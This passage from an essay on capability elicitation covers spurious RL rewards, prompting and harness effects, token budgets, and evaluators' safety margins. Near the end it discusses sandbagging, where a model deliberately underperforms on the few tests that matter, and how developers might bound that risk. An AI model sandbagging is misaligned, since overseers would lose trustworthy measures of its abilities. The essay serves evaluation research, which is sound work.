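Shao and colleagues then forced models to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21 from random rewards. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt also sometimes improved the Qwen model's score. The original 49.4% was therefore a poor measure of the Qwen model's ability, and much of what RLVR seemed to teach it could be elicited with one sentence.

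More frequent use of code doesn't fully explain the gains. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code in every answer and its accuracy with code had stayed the same, it would have reached about 61%, short of the 71% it got with random rewards. When the team rewarded the model for matching a wrong answer, but not if its response used Python, MATH-500 scores improved as much as before. Some other habit must have changed too, and the team suggests that the model repeated itself less. When rewarded for correct answers, the model used code more at first and then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which the team sees as a sign of real learning.

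Another explanation is data contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data contained the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this kind of research to contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. It counts questions as leaked if the model gets them wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper is meant to explain.

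The competition results are consistent with some memorisation. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, the spurious and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that had only memorised answers couldn't do. When they retold the problems as different stories, it stopped using code. The model seems to have learned a method that works on familiar kinds of problems, and perhaps some of the answers as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says its own training data is unlikely to have overlapped with Qwen2.5-Math's, but the model could still have seen the test questions.

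The two versions of *Spurious Rewards* interpret the gains differently. The first suggested that RLVR was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving capability. Both can be true, because elicitation raises a model's ordinary score without raising its maximum. But if the model was recalling answers, the gain is not evidence of better reasoning or of a hidden ability to reason.

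This also affects how far the earlier experiments generalise. Karan and Du used two Qwen models and Phi-3.5-mini, and most of the maths models that Yue and colleagues studied were Qwen models. The Llama model that Yue and colleagues studied showed the same crossing, so at least that result doesn't depend on Qwen alone.

### How small a change is enough

The random rewards carried no information about maths, so they can't have taught the model any. Most training is less clear-cut, so researchers need another way to tell elicitation from teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests counting how many weights have to change. Changing as few as 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully finetuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands.

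A hundred 16-bit weights can hold at most 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. The paper describes each trained weight as part of a code that gives access to knowledge elsewhere in the network.

The proposed test uses the whole curve instead of a single point. The researchers found that a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, describes how the recovered share of the gap grows with the number of trained weights. One can write such a curve as

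$$g(n)=\frac{1}{1+(n_{50}/n)^{s}}$$

where *n* is the number of trained weights, *n*₅₀ the number that recovers half of the gap, and *s* the steepness. A curve that passes through 50% at 50 weights and 95% at 5,000 has *s* of about 0.64, and reaches 81% at 500 weights.

Suppose a developer fits this curve to the symptom model and gets an *n*₅₀ of 50. A second model of the same size that has never seen a medical text might need 500,000 weights to recover half of its gap, because it has to store the medical knowledge in them. The first result would point to elicitation and the second to teaching. The curve had the same shape across tasks, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models too. The paper calls this only a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching. A model could know most of a task but lack one part of it, and its curve might then fall between the two.

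*Bits That Count* strengthens the case with controlled experiments that varied whether a model already had relevant knowledge. Models without it needed orders of magnitude more information from training to reach a similar level. Like PGR, though, counting weights does not measure abilities that full finetuning fails to bring out.

The same kind of measurement could help settle the argument about RLVR. If training a few hundred weights gave nearly all of the improvement in maths, that would be good evidence that the base model could already do most of it. If the improvement on the hardest problems required training millions, Yue and colleagues' conclusion would look too general.

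### The loss of variety after preference tuning

RLVR narrows a model's range of solutions, and tuning on human preferences similarly narrows the range of its ordinary writing. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model finetuned on demonstrations with versions that were then trained with RLHF. The models summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. For each of 500 inputs, the researchers sampled 16 outputs and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

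RLHF improved the outputs, including on kinds of input that weren't in the training data, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. But outputs for the same input became much less varied, and on some measures even outputs for different inputs became more alike. The RLHF models were compared with models already finetuned on demonstrations, so the results don't show how much of the base model's variety was lost in that earlier finetuning.

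Less variety can lower pass@k even when the average score stays the same. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.4 on each attempt, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@8 is 98%. If it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 40%.

Raters may cause some of this loss themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over unusual text. The formula for finetuning with a penalty shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose raters' reward for an answer is its real quality *u*(*a*) plus a bonus τ ln *p*₀(*a*) for being likely under the base model. Putting this into the formula gives

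$$q^*(a)\propto p_0(a)^{\,1+\tau/\beta}\;e^{u(a)/\beta}$$

This raises the base model's probabilities to a power, as Karan and Du do on purpose. Suppose a base model tells one joke about coffee 40% of the time and four others 15% of the time each, and all five are equally funny. If τ is three times β, the exponent is 4, and the tuned model tells the first joke 93% of the time. This sharpening helps when there is one correct answer and it is already the model's most likely one, but when many answers are equally good, it makes most of them rare.

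The jokes a tuned model rarely tells may still be easy to elicit. A prompting method called verbalized sampling has the model write several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and give a probability for each. Software then picks among them using those probabilities. The model can't fill the list by repeating its most likely answer. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so any variety it restores was suppressed rather than lost.

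It isn't clear that verbalized sampling needs the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to list all the answers. It used simple questions with many correct answers and measured the share of possible answers each prompt covered when the model could give up to 100. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the plain request covered 92% and verbalized sampling 89%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 78%. Most of the benefit seems to come from just asking for a list, and a user who asked for only one answer wouldn't see how many more the model could give.

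Variety also matters for later training, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never samples. *PRISM* (2026) still describes the loss of variety as a problem for tuned models in general. It proposes training models so that users can request different kinds of answer. In maths and programming, this kept the model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning, whereas variety collapsed when the model had ordinary supervised finetuning beforehand.

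## Released models that turned out to do more than first tests showed

Users and testers have often found that a released model could do more than its first scores suggested. These cases are the most direct evidence that early tests can miss abilities, because the same weights produced both the low and the high score. They can also mislead, because the method that raised the score may have supplied part of the ability.

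### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) described an early case in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions for text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT. Their method uses two prompts. The first contains the question and the added sentence, and the model responds by writing out its reasoning. The second repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that the model gives an answer software can score.

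| Test | Plain prompt | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Following a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

An earlier team had finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on GSM8K and reached 33% accuracy. The comparison is loose because text-davinci-002 was a later model, but it suggests that finetuning had failed to elicit some ability that one sentence in the prompt elicited.

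Some of these gains are smaller than they look. The coin question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the 12.8% score mostly reflects replies that the software couldn't read as answers. With a different closing phrase, the two scores were 53.8% and 87.8%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the format. The same phrase hardly changed the MultiArith gain.

The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must in some sense already have been able to do the sums. But writing out the steps also gives it more computation before it answers and a place to keep intermediate results. Without these, it may be unable to do the same sums, just as a person may be able to multiply three-digit numbers on paper but not in their head.

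### Gains measured in training compute

By 2023 there were many such methods, and their gains were hard to compare because each team used different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If *f*(*C*) is the score of a plain model trained with compute *C*, and *p*\* is the score of the same model with the method added, then

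$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C},\qquad\text{where } f(C')=p^*$$

On GSM8K, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model with step-by-step prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from the prompting is about 540/62, or 9.

A large CEG doesn't always mean a large improvement. If plain models gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds 10 points has a CEG of about 3. If they gain only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 10 points give a CEG of 100.

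| Method | Weights changed? | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one group of language tests, about 2 on two others |
| Step-by-step prompting | No | About 9 on several tests |
| LATS, a program that searches through possible actions | No | Over 10 on programming |
| Toolformer, trained to use a calculator and search engine | Yes | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation |
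| InstructGPT | Yes | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests |

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, so many of their figures are only lower bounds, and they have little confidence in any single one. They also found that step-by-step prompting helped some newer models less. Still, most of the methods they reviewed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would (a compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, above 5). When a method needed finetuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

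The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) counts all gains alike, whatever their source. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at maths because it could use a calculator, so its score isn't evidence of a hidden ability to multiply. For some tasks the CEG is undefined, because the plain model can't do them at all. For example, a model that only produces text can't run a chemistry experiment until someone connects it to the equipment, however long its developers train it.

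### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

In 2026, a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 prompted a public argument about the difference between revealing a model's ability and supplying it. The games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters.

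OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced older material with a summary (called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation behind the benchmark tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

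| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The widely reported scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

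### What the adapter revealed and what it supplied

The adapter probably revealed an ability Astra already had. It contains no hints about the games and no program for solving them, and it preserves only records of play and Astra's own work. OpenAI trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning still available, so the Standard harness tested Astra under conditions it wasn't trained for. Sol, a rough control, reached only 38.3% with the same two settings on a different set of games, so the settings don't solve puzzles by themselves.

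The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view and credits the 99.9% to an assembled system. This view also has some merit. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Deciding what to remember is a skill, and software that stores nearly everything makes it less necessary. On this view, Astra's lower score reflects a real weakness that the adapter works around.

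I think both accounts are right about different abilities. The adapter revealed that Astra could work out the games, and it supplied some of the memory. Memory of the game itself seems to matter a good deal. In the row for no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, presumably because of how it handled the record of past moves.

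The case is weaker evidence about prompting and finetuning than it first appears, because OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. The low scores came from a test that gave the models less help than ordinary customers got, so the ability the benchmark missed may already have been present in everyday use.

Using different harnesses can also make comparisons between models misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, gives Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% as the fair one.

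In a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers, planners and models of each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. NVIDIA claims that its agent system, AVO, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for that model, which was tested only at high effort because testing time was short.

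Testing a harness with a weaker model can help to separate abilities the harness adds from abilities it reveals in the model. If the harness raises a weak model's score as much as a strong one's, the gain probably comes from the harness. But a smaller gain for the weak model doesn't show that the harness revealed the strong model's abilities, because the weak model may have used the tools badly. For example, a harness that searches thousands of moves could seem to reveal a strong model's skill at planning when the model only ran the search competently.

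### How much the harness matters elsewhere

Astra's gap was unusually large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, testing five models on general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model worked in three scaffolds (harnesses). One alternated between reasoning and acting, one split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before starting.

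The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by 28 points when attempts affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points when they count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the difference may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organised the work.

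*ReCreate* (2026) compares five public programming agents that all used GPT-4o. The best agent solved 147 of 300 software problems, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five. The paper attributes the extra 37 to differences between scaffolds. Some of the 37 are probably due to luck, because running a single agent several times would also solve more problems than running it once.

In other tests the harness mattered less. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a deliberately minimal programming agent that reportedly solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers removed some of the tools agents used in cybersecurity tasks. Scores fell slightly, and the agents mostly found simple substitutes, though they used more tokens.

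### Larger budgets

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use, mainly to save money and time. A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, just like one that can't do the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised the limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

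| Test | Typical limit | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

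The budget increases differ greatly in size. The SWE-Bench Pro limit didn't double, so the small gain there is weak evidence of how models respond to bigger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain too, because the team used only 12 problems.

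HealthBench is the closest of these tests to the traveller's question about a swollen calf, and raising the limit 625-fold barely improved results on it. Repeated submissions did help. The success rate was 14 points higher when the team counted a conversation as a success if any submission passed a threshold, rather than only the first. But models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a patient would still have needed someone to pick out the best.

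A model's score with a large budget depends partly on whether it gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Learning that an answer is wrong gives the model new information, so part of the larger gain came from the feedback rather than the model's own ability. Even the 9-point gain depended on the scoring, which gave credit if any submission was correct.

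The token budget has a much larger effect in cybersecurity, where an agent can often check for itself whether an attack worked. AISI measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to 14. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

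Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI found that newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones. Over the past year, the trend it measured was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A test with a low limit can therefore underestimate both today's models and the rate of progress. AISI has still kept the 2.5-million limit in some of its work because it found that, without it, models succeeded too often on the available tasks for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

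According to Starace, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, regards the time horizons it publishes as reasonable lower bounds, so the models may be able to do more than these figures show. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Starace also cites a forecasting paper in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

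### Recognising an author

All of these testers knew which ability they were looking for. Some users of the GPT-4 base model said it could identify who wrote a text, an ability that no standard test had covered. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried it as a writing assistant, and it recognised him from his draft. A programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link that contained her name and led to the place where she stored her drafts.

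The ability is plausible, because knowing who wrote a text helps to predict its next word. For a draft *d* with words *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the odds between two possible authors *a* and *b* are

$$\frac{P(a\mid d)}{P(b\mid d)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\prod_i\frac{P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},a)}{P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},b)}$$

If the real author is on average 2% more likely than another candidate to choose each word, a 500-word draft multiplies the odds in the real author's favour by about 20,000. A model that has read enough of someone's published work could pick up differences that small, and a draft's subject is usually a stronger clue to who wrote it than its style.

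These stories are weak evidence, though. Nobody counted how often the model named the wrong person, and people are much more likely to retell a correct guess. Drexler is also well known and writes about distinctive subjects. A systematic test would use unpublished drafts by many authors, including obscure ones, and count both right and wrong names. It would also give the same drafts to the base model and the chat model to find out whether tuning had hidden the ability.

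Some researchers argue that tests of chat models would miss abilities like recognizing an author from their writing. Developers train chat models not to make things up, which can also make them less likely to offer a bold guess that happens to be right. Most tests also set a specific task, whereas the recognition appeared when the base model was continuing someone's writing. The argument is convincing as a point about discovery, because testers have to think of a task before they can try to elicit the ability. Once somebody has described the ability, a tester can ask a chat model to guess the author and tell it that wrong guesses are fine. If the model still refuses, light finetuning might help.

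This kind of ability could matter for safety because a model that can link a person's public writing to an anonymous account could help someone write a convincing fraudulent message. A test that only asked the model to build fake websites wouldn't detect this ability.

### How evaluators allow for what they missed

Evaluators know that their scores may be too low, and some now account for this in their methods. Under METR's elicitation guidelines (2024), testers aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with plausible improvements after training, rather than what it does as released, because someone who wants to misuse a model may finetune it or build better software around it. Testers improve their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and then measure the result on another.

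In a companion report, METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for later improvements. METR roughly estimated how much modest extra effort could add, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar buffer, with protective measures that start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The size of such a margin is partly a guess because past gains vary widely. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith by 61 points, while the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 4 to 6 points.

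The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires elicitation. Such rules can require developers to make a serious effort with suitable tools and a reasonable budget, but they can't require them to find methods that nobody has invented yet.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines what a developer would have to show before treating a test result as an upper bound. It first separates out the risk from people who misuse a model. For this risk, a developer can hire a team to attack the system. If the team is more skilled and better staffed than the likely attackers, its best result is a reasonable bound, provided the developer repeats the exercise as published methods improve.

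Bounding what the model might do on its own once it is in use is harder. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer has to list the ways the model might score below its ability and argue that helpful-only training would have removed most of them. The training would probably remove reluctance to do harmful tasks, because that reluctance would show up during training and the developer could correct it. It may not remove sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the model could sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

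The other approach is to finetune the model on the dangerous task. This supports an upper bound on the model's capability if any underperformance in the final test would also have occurred in training, and if training would have removed it. The second condition fails when the trainers can't tell the model's best work from its ordinary work, which is the problem Cotra described with health advice. It also fails when human demonstrations are worse than what the model could do using its own methods. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to work as people do might have made them worse.

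Redwood Research adds that experiments with planted abilities can't remove all doubt, because nobody can build such an experiment for an ability that no known method brings out.

### Why a flat curve isn't a ceiling

Text-davinci-002's scores on GSM8K show how easily a tester can mistake the limit of a method for the limit of a model. The model got 15.6% of the problems right with two solved examples in the prompt, and the same percentage with eight. A tester who varied only the number of examples could reasonably have reported that the model had reached its limit. With the same weights, Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", 48.7% with eight examples that had the reasoning written out, and 51.5% by combining the two.

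Each of those results proved that the previous estimate was too low, at least for a model allowed to write out its reasoning, but none proved that 51.5% was the most the model could do. A failed search for a better method makes it more likely that the best score so far is the model's limit, especially if the search was long and varied, but it can't rule out a method that nobody has tried.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost no room for a higher score. If someone builds a harness that lets Astra solve much harder games, this benchmark won't measure the improvement.
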